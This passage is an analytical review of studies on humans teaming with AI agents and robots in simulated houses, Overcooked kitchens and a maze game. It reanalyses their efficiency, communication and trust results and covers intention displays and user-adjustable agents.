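All six versions succeeded in 73% or 74% of tasks, so they differed mainly in speed. When objects were hidden, two separate planners needed 31% more steps than a single agent. Searching explains only part of the slowdown, because the two planners still needed 20% more steps when they knew where everything was.

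An action counts as wasted if it succeeds but brings the task no closer to completion. The separate planners repeated parts of the task because they could not determine whether their partner had done them. They also moved objects that the task did not involve, and sometimes undid finished work. With a second body, the pair picked up its first object 127 steps sooner than the single agent, but it lost far more time than that afterwards.

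Even the planner that controlled both bodies used only 9% fewer steps than a single agent. Because a second body saved so little time with this model, a moderate amount of duplicated work was enough to cancel the benefit.

### People with robots

In the human-in-the-loop evaluation, participants steered the human figure with a keyboard and mouse in a web browser, where a small window showed what their partner could see. They did the tasks alone, with a second person steering the robot, or with one of two robots run by a language model. The prompted robot used the 70-billion-parameter model with written instructions and no further training. The fine-tuned robot used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which the researchers had trained to imitate 15,889 successful robot actions by the larger model. In their automated tests, the smaller model took 0.53 seconds per planning step, compared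 with 4.55 seconds for the larger one.

These are the results for the first 1,000 tasks, the validation set. A relative efficiency below 100 again means that working with the partner took longer than working alone. Task offloading is the share of the work that the robot's body did.

| Who did the tasks | Success | Steps | Relative efficiency | Task offloading | Wasted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
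| One person | 93% | 3,047 | 100 | – | 9% |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 129 | 59% | 15% |
| Person and prompted robot | 91% | 4,268 | 71 | 16% | 12% |
| Person and fine-tuned robot | 92% | 3,443 | 88 | 26% | 13% |

Two people finished faster than one person working alone. But a person working with the fine-tuned robot took 13% longer than a person alone, and a person working with the prompted robot took 40% longer.

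On the second set of 1,000 tasks, the test set, the fine-tuned robot instead reduced the steps people needed from 3,938 alone to 3,403, a relative efficiency of 116. With the prompted robot they needed 4,080, which is too close to 3,938 to show a difference. The paper's text nevertheless says that both robots slowed people down on these tasks too. If the reported margins are standard errors, the fine-tuned robot's loss on the first set and its gain on the second are each about four standard errors, so neither looks like chance. Averaged over both sets, the prompted robot slowed people down, from 3,492 steps alone to 4,174, while the fine-tuned robot made almost no difference, at 3,423.

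### A quarter of the work and no time saved

Task offloading counts finished pieces of work, but how long a job takes also depends on when each piece is finished. Suppose the robot takes the candles off the table while the person fetches the plates. If the robot is slow, the person has to wait, because the candles must be cleared before the plates go down. If it puts the candles in the wrong room, the person has to find them and move them again. The robot might still get credit for other objects it moved correctly, even though the person would have finished sooner alone.

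Let T be the number of steps the person needs alone and f the share of that work the robot takes over. If w is the number of extra steps the person spends waiting, checking and correcting, the team needs about

(1 − f)·T + w

steps, and the robot saves time only if w is smaller than f·T. With the fine-tuned robot on the first set, f·T is 0.26 × 3,047, or 792 steps. The team's total of 3,443 implies that w was about 1,190. For the prompted robot, a saving of 488 steps came with about 1,710 extra ones. These are rough figures, since the robot's share of the finished work may differ from the time it would have taken a person.

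Wasted actions can't explain much of the extra time human–robot teams took, because two people working together wasted a larger share of their actions than either human–robot team and were still the fastest. Chang and colleagues also mention poor exploration, so this table splits each total at the point when somebody first picks up an object. The steps after that point are one reported average subtracted from another, which assumes that both averages cover the same rounds.

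| Who did the tasks | First set: before pickup | First set: after | Second set: before pickup | Second set: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 2,459 | 588 | 2,737 | 1,200 |
| Two people | 1,762 | 607 | 1,890 | 778 |
| Person and prompted robot | 2,624 | 1,643 | 2,450 | 1,631 |
| Person and fine-tuned robot | 2,165 | 1,278 | 2,162 | 1,241 |

Teams with the fine-tuned robot reached their first object sooner than people alone on both sets. On the first set, they took more than twice as long as a lone person to finish after that, so they were slower overall. On the second set, teams and lone people took about the same time after the first pickup, so the teams finished sooner. For each robot, teams needed nearly the same number of steps after the first pickup on both sets, although people alone needed twice as many on the second. The robot's pace may have determined how long this part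 of the job took, but the study did not test that.

The robots' slow decisions probably account for much of the lost time. With a simulated person, the two models needed almost the same number of steps (3,295 and 3,229). With real people, the larger, slower model needed 825 more steps than the smaller one. On the second set, the larger model's simulated teams succeeded in 63% of tasks, against 51% for the smaller model's, but people finished sooner with the smaller model. Chang and colleagues conclude that faster planning matters more with people than a higher success rate in simulation. But the two models also differ in size and training, and the researchers did not slow the smaller one down to isolate the effect of speed.

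The division of work fits this explanation too. The prompted robot did about 60% of the work next to a simulated person who planned just as slowly, but only 16% next to real people, who got to most things first. The robot did 59% of the work when a person steered it, so its body did not cause the drop.

### Why nearly every task succeeded

Every kind of team succeeded in more than 90% of tasks in the first set and 85% to 89% in the second. As in the two-object study, these rates are a poor measure of the robots, because people made up for the robots' mistakes. The simulated person seldom did, and teams with the fine-tuned robot succeeded in only 51% of tasks in the second set when the partner was simulated, compared with 87% when the partner was real, although the robot used the same planner.

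The scoring also raised the success rates. Participants who failed a task were told why, for example that they had done things in the wrong order, and each task could be tried up to three times. The researchers kept a successful try if there was one. If each try had an independent 59% chance of success, 93% of tasks would succeed at least once in three tries. The true rate for a single try may be higher than 59%, since some tasks are much harder than others, but it must be lower than the published figure unless no retry ever succeeded. The step counts also come from the chosen tries, and someone on a third try may already have known where the objects were.

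The paper's headline comparison, in which people solve 93% of the tasks and language models 30%, is uneven. The models had one try, and their 30% comes from the hardest version of the test, in which the robot used learned skills that could fail and a map built from camera images. With perfect skills and a correct map, the same model solved 73% of the tasks.

### Why the two-object robots saved time

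The robots that Puig and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning saved people time. But the two studies differ in too many ways for us to conclude that reinforcement learning makes better helpers than language models do.

Puig and colleagues' robots did not have to search, interpret a request or do steps in a set order. Their planners had practised the exact task with a partner and lost a little reward for every step the task took. PARTNR's prompted robot had no such practice. Its fine-tuned robot had learned to copy a larger model's actions and was not rewarded in training for saving its partner time.

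The skills also differed. PARTNR's robot had to open furniture and explore whole rooms, and its performance depended heavily on doing so reliably. In tests with a simulated person, switching to learned skills nearly doubled the number of steps, to 6,495, and cut success from 73% to 57%. The earlier planner was a small network that chose among a few skills, so it didn't have to write out its reasoning before every choice. Neither study separated these causes, which researchers could do by giving the language model the two-object task or making the small network wait four seconds before each decision. The fine-tuned robot's gain on the second set of tasks also shows that the choice of tasks alone can determine whether the robot helps or hinders.

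### Later models and simulated people

Both robots ran on language models from 2024, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what current models would do. Other researchers have since tested stronger models on the same tasks, but with a language model in place of the human partner.

Li, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* that more capable models did not make teamwork faster. With separate planners and hidden objects, OpenAI's GPT-4o needed 5,375 steps and its reasoning model o3-mini 4,977, compared with 3,295 for Llama 3.1. Results varied widely between tasks, and the models completed different numbers of tasks because each ran for a fixed ten hours. When every object was visible from the start, GPT-4o and o3-mini needed only 1,831 and 1,952 steps, about as many as Llama. The extra steps seem to arise when two separate planners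 have to search a house together. Li and colleagues attribute o3-mini's extra steps to its longer thinking time, but GPT-4o reasons less before acting and needed even more steps.

Other studies let the two planners exchange messages. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a chat channel. When both planners chose at the same moment, they picked the same action on the same object 94% of the time without the channel and under 2% with it. But the success rate also fell, from 71% to 53%. Neither planner had seen about two-thirds of the objects they mentioned. The size of the drop in success is a little uncertain, because the printed rates are impossible with the 80 rounds the paper reports, though they would fit 51.

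Training can make such messages useful. In *LLawCo*, Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026) had a model review its failed rounds and write a few general rules, such as keeping track of where objects are. They then trained it on successful rounds, with reasoning that referred to the rules. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this cut the number of steps from 3,295 to 2,527 and slightly raised success. That eliminated the slowdown from coordination but brought no gain in speed over a single agent, which had needed 2,519 steps. The smaller Qwen-3-14B improved from 2,563 steps to 2,132.

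Chang and colleagues had suggested that robots would work faster if they could infer their partner's intentions. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. Letting each planner see what its partner was doing when both were in the same room reduced wasted effort for every model. Letting planners share object locations cut the number of steps by up to 25%. But asking a planner to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. The Llama models predicted the wrong type of action more than half the time, even with complete information about where everything was.

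None of these four studies involved people, so they provide no later measurement to compare with the 129-person study. Their step counts may also not reflect the delay that seems to have mattered most in that study. In Chang and colleagues' simulated tests, a planner almost nine times as fast reduced the number of steps by only 2%, but with people on the first set of tasks it reduced them by 19%.

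## Does talking to the agent help?

People who worked with PARTNR's robots lost time waiting for them, checking their work and correcting it. Talking might prevent some of this, because a robot could tell its partner which rooms it has searched or which job it will do next. Two experiments with language-model agents tested this, and their results seem to conflict. In a simulated house, people trusted an agent more when it could chat with them, and they finished in fewer steps. In a fast kitchen game, the teams that could not exchange messages scored highest.

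Both results may be right. A message takes time to send and read, and it is worth that time only if it tells the partner something useful that they didn't already know. Each player in the house could see only one room at a time, while both players in the kitchen could see everything.

### Chat in a house with hidden rooms

*Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces CoELA, an agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. It works with one partner on household tasks such as setting the table or putting the groceries in the fridge. Each task has three to five goals, and the two have to search the rooms and cupboards for the objects they need.

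Sending a message takes one time step, the same as picking up a plate, so the agent has to decide whether a message is worth sending. GPT-4 first writes the most useful message it can, based on the task, what the agent has seen and the conversation so far. The software then adds sending that message to a list of possible actions, such as searching a cupboard, and GPT-4 picks one. In one round, the agent found the last plate the team needed and picked it up instead of sending a message, although its partner had asked it to share any progress.

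Eight people completed 80 trials in the user study. They worked with the chatting agent, with the same agent without chat, with an older planning program, or alone. The planning program chose its actions by searching through possible plans and sent messages from three templates, which covered what it had finished, what it would do next and what it had found in each room. Participants rated each partner on a seven-point scale after working with it.

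Teams with the chatting agent took fewer steps on average than teams with the planning program or with a silent version of the agent. The researchers show these averages only in a bar chart and report no significance test. For scale, two copies of the agent needed 57 steps on average for the same kind of task. The effect on trust is clearer, with people rating their trust in the chatting agent at 6.3 and in the silent one at 4.7 (p = .0003). They also preferred the chatting agent to the planning program, which sent messages but could not hold a conversation.

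The p-value comes from a t-test over the trials, which treats each rating as independent. But eight people gave all the ratings, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. A safer test uses one number per person. Let dᵢ be person i's average trust in the chatting agent minus their average trust in the silent one. With eight people, the test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √8)

where d̄ is the average of the eight differences and s is their standard deviation. If d̄ is 1.6, the result is significant at the 5% level as long as s is below about 1.9. For s to be that large, people would have to disagree so much that about one in five trusted the silent agent more. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Even with s = 1, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 2.4 points.

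It is also unclear what the rating measured, because the question asked how much people trusted their partner, whether they would feel safe doing the task with it, and whether they would rather work alone. Someone could have given a 7 just because they enjoyed the partner's company.

Chat did not significantly improve performance when two copies of the agent worked together. The researchers attribute this to the overhead of each message and the model's limited ability to work out what its partner knows. In one failed exchange, an agent told its partner to put an object into a container while the partner was already doing so. With a weaker model, ChatGPT, the agents sent more messages, most of them useless, and needed 80 steps instead of 57, partly because they also planned badly.

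People may have been better at choosing what to say. In one round, a person reported their progress and suggested which rooms each player should search. The agent replied with a matching plan, and the two divided the house perfectly. The researchers selected this single example, so it shows that chat can help the players coordinate, but not how often it does.

### Messages in a real-time kitchen

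Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested messages in a version of Overcooked. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and intend. Players made three kinds of burger to order in a redesigned Counter Circuit, a kitchen that loops around a central counter. A correct burger earned 15 to 25 points, and a wrong or missed order lost 10 points. The pan caught fire if nobody took the cooked beef off in time.

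The researchers intended messages to be useful in this kitchen. The burgers shared ingredients, so a player who saw their partner pick up bread could not tell which order it was for.

The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was still too slow to choose every move in a real-time game. Hand-written rules therefore controlled the agent from moment to moment, and the model revised the agent's plans every 25 time steps. In half of the games, the model also wrote a short description of the person's habits every 75 steps, such as which orders they did first, and used it to adjust the agent's behaviour.

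The researchers randomly divided 80 people into four groups and later excluded 12 people because of missing data or passive play. The groups differed in who could send messages: both players, only the person, only the agent, or nobody. Each person played three games with each version of the agent. People sent messages by clicking one of 11 buttons, most of which said that the team needed a certain item. The agent could write any sentence of up to ten words.

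The table gives the average of each person's best score in three games.

| Who could send messages | People | Agent without a model of the person | Agent with a model of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 177 | 181 |
| Only the person | 17 | 176 | 169 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 16 | 164 | 165 |

The group without messages scored about 15 points more than the group with two-way messages. The paper calls the effect of messages significant but does not give a p-value for the scores. The reported standard deviations imply a 95% margin of error of roughly ±13 to ±19 points, depending on how similar each person's two scores were. It is therefore uncertain whether two-way messages lowered scores, but they are unlikely to have raised them by more than about five points.

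Using the best of three games also hides the bad ones. The two-way group averaged 0.77 more failures (missed orders, wrong dishes and fires) than the group in which only the person could send messages (p < .01).

Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, although one person sent more than 15 in a single game. They said sending messages added to their workload and hurt their play. Most people whose agent could write to them said they found it hard to pay attention to the messages and instead watched what the agent did. Those who did read the messages said they avoided some duplicated work by leaving alone any job the agent said it was doing.

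If people seldom sent messages and mostly ignored the ones they received, it is hard to see how two-way messaging could have lowered their scores by 15 points. The text may have distracted people even when they did not read it properly. The groups may also have differed in skill, since each had fewer than 20 people and nobody played in more than one.

### An agent that seems to understand

Modelling the person did not improve the score either. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' user study, the versions of the agent with and without the model scored about the same, and the one with the model did only two percentage points more of the work. Before the study, they had paired both versions with a fixed, rule-based partner for ten games each. The version with the model averaged 136 points and the version without it 115.5. They call this improvement significant, but the reported standard deviations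 give a p-value of about .12.

People nevertheless felt that the agent with the model understood them better (p < .001, a fairly small effect). According to the paper's text, this was true in every group, but in the group where only the person could send messages, the printed averages favor the other agent, 4.00 to 3.59 out of 5. Based on the printed figures, the agent with the model leads by less than 0.1 points on average across all 68 people. If the paper accidentally swapped that group's two figures, the lead would be about 0.3, which fits the reported effect size better.

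When asked how they could tell whether the agent understood them, people mostly described its actions. They felt understood when the agent took jobs that complemented their own and did not repeat what they had just done. Some noticed that the agent's messages did not match its actions, a problem that can't arise with a silent agent.

### When a message is worth its time

A simple calculation shows how chat could help in the house and fail in the kitchen. Let g be the time the team saves if a message improves the partner's plan, q the probability that it does so, and c the time both players spend sending and reading it. On average, the message saves

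q·g − c

Suppose that searching a room takes 20 steps and there is a 50% chance that your partner is about to search a room you have already searched. A one-step message saves 9 steps on average (0.5 × 20 − 1). Suppose instead that you are in a kitchen where doing the same job twice wastes 10 steps. You and your partner can watch each other, so a message has only a 10% chance of preventing the duplication. If it takes three steps to reach for the mouse, click and read, the message loses 2 steps on average (0.1 × 10 − 3). These numbers are invented, but the two experiments probably differed in both the chance that a message would prevent wasted work and the number of steps a message took.

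In the house, a player could not know what was in another room, or whether their partner had already searched it, without going there or being told. In the kitchen, players could see all the objects and orders and everything their partner did. They could not see their partner's intentions, but could often work them out by watching for another second or two. The buttons were also a poor way to share plans, because a person could say that the team needed lettuce but not that they were about to chop it.

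The house and the kitchen also differed in how much a message held up the task. In the house, people clicked on actions at their own pace and the researchers counted steps, so a message counted as one step even if it took a minute to write. In the kitchen, the clock kept running. People steered with the arrow keys and had to move a hand to the mouse to send a message, while the beef went on cooking. An agent that displays its intentions on the screen might hold up the task less, because nobody has to type or click.

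The studies also measured different things. The strongest result from the house is about trust, but the questionnaire in the kitchen study had no questions about trust. The kitchen players may have trusted a talking agent more without scoring higher with it, in which case the results would not conflict.

All of this is inference, because neither study varied what the players could see or how fast they had to act. The studies also used different language models, and people typed freely in one but could only press buttons in the other. A direct test would use one kitchen and vary both whether part of it is hidden from each player and whether the clock stops during messages. Comparing all four combinations would separate the benefit of the information from the time lost sending it.

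### A maze with different walls for each player

A third experiment combined hidden information with a turn-based game. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) used a computer version of the board game Gnomes at Night. Two players take turns moving a single piece through a nine-by-nine maze to reach a treasure. Each player sees a different set of walls and is blocked only by their own, so one player can sometimes move the piece where the other can't. Only one of them knows where the treasure is.

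The researchers built an agent that handles language and planning separately. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gives each of the person's messages one of nine labels. Five labels stand for moves, including staying put, and the other four stand for accepting, refusing, asking a question, and saying nothing relevant. A planning program then simulates 100 ways the game could continue and picks a move. If several moves look equally good, it picks the one the person asked for.

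At first, the agent assumes the person can move in any direction. When it asks for a move and the person refuses, it records that move as blocked at that position. If the person asks for a move that the agent's own walls prevent, the agent tells them. Both players gradually learn about walls they cannot see.

The labels lose detail, but they made the person's messages easier for the language model to use. In tests on conversations between human players, GPT-3.5 chose the right label 74% of the time but correctly predicted the player's next move only 53% of the time when asked for it directly.

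The 150 participants played five rounds with another person, with this agent, or with a mute version that used the same planning program. Teams with the talking agent needed fewer turns than teams with the mute version in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was significant (p < .05). The analysis treated 630 rounds as independent, but they probably came from only about 126 teams, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value implies.

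People sent the talking agent about nine messages a round, even though they had to type them, while most people in the kitchen sent fewer than one per game. The agent sent about 18 a round, and its messages were about twice as long as its partner's. Pairs of people sent about seven messages each.

In four rounds, teams with the talking agent also took less time than teams with the mute agent, or about the same. Typing could have taken more time than a team gained by using fewer turns, but in most rounds it did not.

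The exception was the fifth round, in which a wall cut the person's side of the maze in two and blocked access to the treasure, so the players had to agree on a long detour. The agent could only discuss the next move, and its teams did slightly worse than those with the mute agent. Pairs of people, who could discuss the whole route, did much better than both. To help, a message therefore has to carry the kind of information the task requires, as well as something the partner doesn't know.

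The results from Gnomes at Night fit the explanation based on hidden information, but they can't show how much the slow pace contributed, because nothing happens in the game while a player types. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of talking, because the mute agent had no way to record walls on the person's side. It learned about them only from refusals, but a better silent agent could have guessed some of them from the moves the person avoided. Chen and colleagues did not ask people how much they trusted either agent.

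The language models in all three studies date from 2023 or 2024. A current model would misread fewer messages and could discuss a longer plan, which should raise q. But a person steering a cook with the arrow keys would still have their hands occupied, so communicating would still interfere somewhat with playing.

### Speech and trust in 2026

Speech leaves the hands free but can cause other delays. The pilot study in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) had 29 people solve a mystery with Misty II, a small social robot that talked to them without a hidden human operator. The robot did not have to move or handle objects, so the task was not embodied in the usual sense. The study also compared two ways of talking rather than speech with silence.

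One version of the robot mostly answered questions and, after a long silence, briefly said it was ready for the next question. The responsive version also offered help and encouragement, and acknowledged when a person seemed frustrated. In the first task, people asked the robot yes-or-no questions to identify a culprit among 24 suspects, because only the robot had seen the security footage. In the second, they searched computer logs for a missing robot's location, and the robot helping them knew no more than they did.

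The main analysis left out five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges. Among the other 24 people, trust averaged 67 out of 100 with the responsive robot and 39 with the plainer one (p = .004). Scores on a second trust questionnaire were 77 and 59 (p = .022). The responsive robot's partners also got more answers right, 66% compared with 60%, but that difference could easily be chance (p = .47).

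The difference was larger in the task that depended on the robot. Nine of 14 people identified the culprit with the responsive robot, compared with three of ten with the plainer one. With so few people, this difference is not significant either (p = .10), but it fits the idea that talking helps most when the partner has information you lack.

The trust result depends on whether the conversation worked. When Heron and Lau included all 29 people and adjusted for attitudes to robots and language background, they estimated that the responsive robot had an advantage of about 7 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. In the 24 better sessions, the adjusted advantage was about 15 points on the first questionnaire. Leaving out failed conversations is reasonable for studying how a working robot affects trust, but less so for predicting how much people would trust the robot in practice,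 where some conversations would also fail.

Even in the better sessions, misheard or garbled speech disrupted nearly a quarter of the exchanges. The responsive robot also took about 20% longer to reply. The paper gives its average response time as 17 milliseconds, but this must mean seconds, since the 33 exchanges in a typical session would otherwise have taken about half a second. A 17-second delay is tolerable in a puzzle, but a reply that late would be useless in a kitchen where the beef is about to burn.

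### Trust that the agent has earned

A higher trust rating is an improvement only if the agent deserves the trust. Suppose an agent reports that ten rooms are empty and is right about seven. One person believes every report and misses whatever is in the other three. Another checks all ten and wastes seven searches. A third checks only the three rooms where the agent was wrong, perhaps because the agent had only glanced into them from the doorway. The first person would probably give the highest trust rating, but the third makes the best use of the agent.

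*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) uses the term calibration error for the gap between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. If T is the share of reports the person expects to be right and R is the share that are right, a simple version is

calibration error = |T − R|

If seven out of ten reports are right, a person who believes all of them has a calibration error of |1 − 0.7|, or 0.3, while someone who expects seven out of ten to be right has an error of zero. The second person may still believe the wrong seven, so a full test also has to check which reports people rely on. The simulation usefully separates calibration error from the amount of trust, but it covers only simulated teams, so we can't tell from its results how well real people judge a talking robot.

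The house, kitchen and maze experiments didn't measure whether people's trust in the agent was warranted. CoELA's trust rating of 6.3 can't be compared with its reliability, because people weren't asked how often they expected the agent to be right. Some of the extra trust may have been deserved, since teams also finished in fewer steps when the agent could chat. But the agent sometimes miscounted the objects still missing, and a fluent message could have made such a mistake more convincing.

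Zhang, Du and colleagues never saw CoELA argue with a partner, which they attribute to language models being trained to follow instructions. Agreeing saves time when the partner's plan is good, but people may come to trust an agent that would have accepted a bad plan just as readily.

Heron and Lau measured both trust and accuracy, and found that neither of the two overall trust scores was related to how many answers people got right. On one subscale, which covered the robot's reliability, people who did better on the tasks gave lower ratings, whereas well-calibrated trust should have led them to give higher ones. That result is fragile, since the researchers looked at many correlations without correcting for their number.

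The extra trust in the responsive robot may still have been partly justified. The researchers judged from the transcripts that it gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the plainer robot, and made fewer unhelpful contributions. A person's score is also an imperfect measure of the robot's reliability, because people can misuse a correct answer. To measure whether trust was warranted, the study needed to record whether people believed the robot more often when it was right.

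Researchers have come closer to this in tasks where the AI has no body. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), people predicted incomes with the help of an AI system. Telling them about the system's performance improved their results, and explanations that conveyed its strengths and weaknesses helped them better judge how much to trust it. A household robot could do something similar by saying that it had searched the shelves but could not see into the back of the cupboard. Its partner would then have reason to check only the back of the cupboard.

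People can also trust a capable system too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) observed teams that could hand quiz questions to AI agents or consider the agents' answers before giving their own. The agents were more accurate than the human teams, but people often relied on them too little. People's decisions varied with the agents' stated confidence and explanations, though the study was observational and can't show that either caused people to rely on an agent. Unlike a trust questionnaire, it does record whether people use the agent's answer when it matters.

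*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether users judge an agent's reliability accurately, and suggests that fluent language may lead them to trust it too much. It proposes showing people how reliably an agent has performed in tests instead of how confident the agent says it is. In a simulated shared house, researchers could test how well users judge reliability with records the simulator already keeps. Each time the agent reports that a room is empty, they could note whether the report was true and whether the person searched the room anyway.

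## Showing intentions and letting people adjust the agent

In a fast game, exchanging messages can take more time than it saves. Researchers have tried two kinds of interface that need no conversation. One shows the agent's next moves on the screen, and the other lets the person choose some of the agent's habits. In Overcooked, teams scored more when people could see good forecasts of the agent's moves. People also preferred a partner they could adjust, even after accounting for the score.

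These gains may come from people predicting the agent better, turning it into a more suitable partner, or just enjoying being in charge.

### Arrows that forecast three moves

An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has no plan to display, because its network outputs only one action at a time. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a second network to predict the agent's moves. This predictor uses only records of play, so it works with any agent and doesn't change how the agent behaves.

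To collect examples, the researchers had the agent play with a copy of itself and with a range of other trained agents. As in Fictitious Co-Play, they kept three checkpoints of each partner. They assumed that people would have some basic skill, so they chose a weakest checkpoint that scored 35% as much as the best. This produced about 496,000 steps of play.

The predictor takes the last ten steps of the game and gives a probability to each possible action for each of the agent's next three moves. Training minimises

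L = −E[ ln p₁(a₁) + ln p₂(a₂) + ln p₃(a₃) ]

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the actions the agent went on to take, and pᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability the predictor had given to each.

Predicting each move separately keeps training simple but can produce a path that the agent would never take. Suppose the agent goes up and then right 40% of the time, right and then up 30% of the time, and left and then up 30% of the time. The most likely first move is up (40%) and the most likely second move is also up (60%), but the agent never goes up twice.

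Participants saw the forecast as a trail of arrows and icons on the kitchen floor. The game ran at five steps a second, so the three-step trail covered the next 0.6 seconds. That gave participants enough time to step out of the way but not to read a sentence.

### What the arrows changed

Wang and colleagues divided 87 participants into three groups. One group saw the predictor's arrows, one saw random arrows, and one saw none. Everyone played two 80-second games in each of five kitchens, one with a self-play agent and one with a Fictitious Co-Play agent.

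Teams with the predictor's arrows scored significantly higher than teams without arrows in four of the five kitchens. The arrows helped with both agents, even though the Fictitious Co-Play agent was already the better partner. A good display can therefore improve results even when the agent is well trained. Random arrows did not raise scores, so the benefit did not come from simply having arrows on the screen.

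The gain almost certainly came from people predicting the agent's moves better, since nobody could control it. In one recorded situation, an agent carrying soup to the serving area could go either way round a counter. The Fictitious Co-Play agent took the upper route, while the self-play agent took the lower one even though the person was standing in it. A person who saw the arrows could tell which route to keep clear.

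The arrows made no difference in Clear Division, a large kitchen where one player can fill the pots and the other can serve. The two cooks' paths hardly cross there, so knowing the agent's next move doesn't help much. But everyone played the kitchens in the same order, with Clear Division last. By then, people had played eight games with the two agents and may have needed the arrows less.

People who saw the predictor's arrows rated their ability to predict the agent's intentions higher than either of the other groups did, but they were no more satisfied with the agent. They rated the team's efficiency higher than people with random arrows did, but not significantly higher than people with no arrows. These comparisons use only the four kitchens where scores had improved. They also treat multiple ratings from the same person as independent, which makes the results look somewhat stronger than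 they are. The researchers did not ask about trust.

The forecasts helped without being very accurate. When the agents played with people, the predictor correctly forecast 60% to 82% of the self-play agent's actions and 77% to 87% of the Fictitious Co-Play agent's, depending on the kitchen. According to the printed figures, accuracy was lower with people than with simulated partners in seven of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, though the paper's text says eight. People probably led the agents into situations missing from the predictor's training, a problem that also affects the agents themselves.

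### A partner with settings

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, gave people some control over what the agent does. Their method, behaviour shaping, adds three personal rewards to the reward that both cooks share:

R′ = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃

R is 1 point for each soup the team delivers. φ₁ equals 1 when the agent itself delivers a soup, φ₂ equals 1 when it puts an onion in a pot, and φ₃ equals 1 when it puts a soup in a dish. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ can be positive or negative. The training program draws new weights at random for each round and gives them to the agent's network as input, alongside its view of the kitchen.

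The network needs the weights as input because the same action can be worth doing in one round and not in the next. Suppose the weight for onions is −1. If the agent adds all three onions to a soup, it loses 3 points and gains 1 when the soup is served, so it does better to leave the onions to its partner. If the weight is +1, the same soup earns it 4 points. The network learns to adjust its cooking to the weights. After training there is no reward, so a person who changes the settings changes only the input.

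The biased partners described earlier also had private rewards with random weights, but researchers used them only to train another agent. Here, people play with the agent whose reward weights can be adjusted. This agent also trains with partners whose weights vary, which should help it work with new partners.

McDonald and Gonzalez tested the agent with 59 people before letting anyone adjust the weights. With all the weights at zero, the agent's teams delivered more soup than teams with an ordinary self-play agent in four of the five original kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where the person's position left the agent to do all three weighted jobs. Changing the weights there had little effect on how the other cook played.

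### Seeing the settings and choosing them

In the main experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the same agent. With the controllable version, before each round they chose "Encourage", "Neutral" or "Discourage" for two behaviours, delivering dishes and putting onions in pots. They could see these settings during play but not change them. The fixed version had random settings that people could see but not change. The hidden version also had random settings, but people could not see them. Each person played three rounds with each version in each of two kitchens, then chose a partner for a final round.

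This table gives the difference in ratings from the hidden version, on a scale with 21 steps. The analysis adjusts for the team's score.

| Version | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings on display | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the person | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Showing people the agent's settings was enough to make it seem more predictable. Letting them choose the settings added almost nothing to this impression, but it made the agent seem more effective and more enjoyable, so better prediction alone can't explain those ratings. In the final round, people were most likely to choose the controllable version in every kitchen.

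It is hard to tell whether people benefit from controlling the agent or only from feeling in control. A person who likes serving soup can get a partner that leaves the serving to them, which is a real benefit even if the score stays the same. But people may also rate a partner higher just because they set it up. A study could separate these effects by secretly giving people their favourite settings in a round where they believe somebody else chose the settings, or by offering controls that do nothing.

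Some evidence suggests that the agent's actual behaviour mattered. People rated the agent higher when they thought it had followed its settings, and this made a bigger difference when they had chosen the settings themselves. However, how much they liked the agent may have affected whether they thought it obeyed. Controls that had no effect would probably disappoint people quickly.

In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even where different settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people accept a lower score for a more predictable partner. But people had only three rounds to try the controls in each kitchen, so many may not have known which settings scored best.

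The experiment does not show whether people prefer adjusting an agent themselves to having it adapt on its own, because the hidden version kept the same random settings throughout.

### Editing the agent between rounds

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer comparison. The study's agent chose its actions with a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the kitchen that ends in an action such as fetching an onion. Fifty people, ten in each of five groups, played four rounds in each of two kitchens.

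The first group could edit the tree after each round. In the second, the agent retrained for five minutes with a model that imitated the person's recent play, and people then saw the new tree. The third group could look at a fixed tree, while the fourth played with the same agent but never saw the tree. The fifth played with a Fictitious Co-Play agent, which used an ordinary neural network.

People who could look at the tree scored no better than people who couldn't. People who could edit it scored better than both groups, but only in Optional Collaboration, a kitchen where mixed soups are worth more and the cooks can make them by sharing ingredients (p < .05 for each comparison). This suggests that the gain came from being able to change what the agent did.

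Seeing the tree may have been less useful than seeing arrows because people had to remember its rules during the next round and work out which one applied. The original trees also had only two or three possible endings, so people could learn little from them. With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

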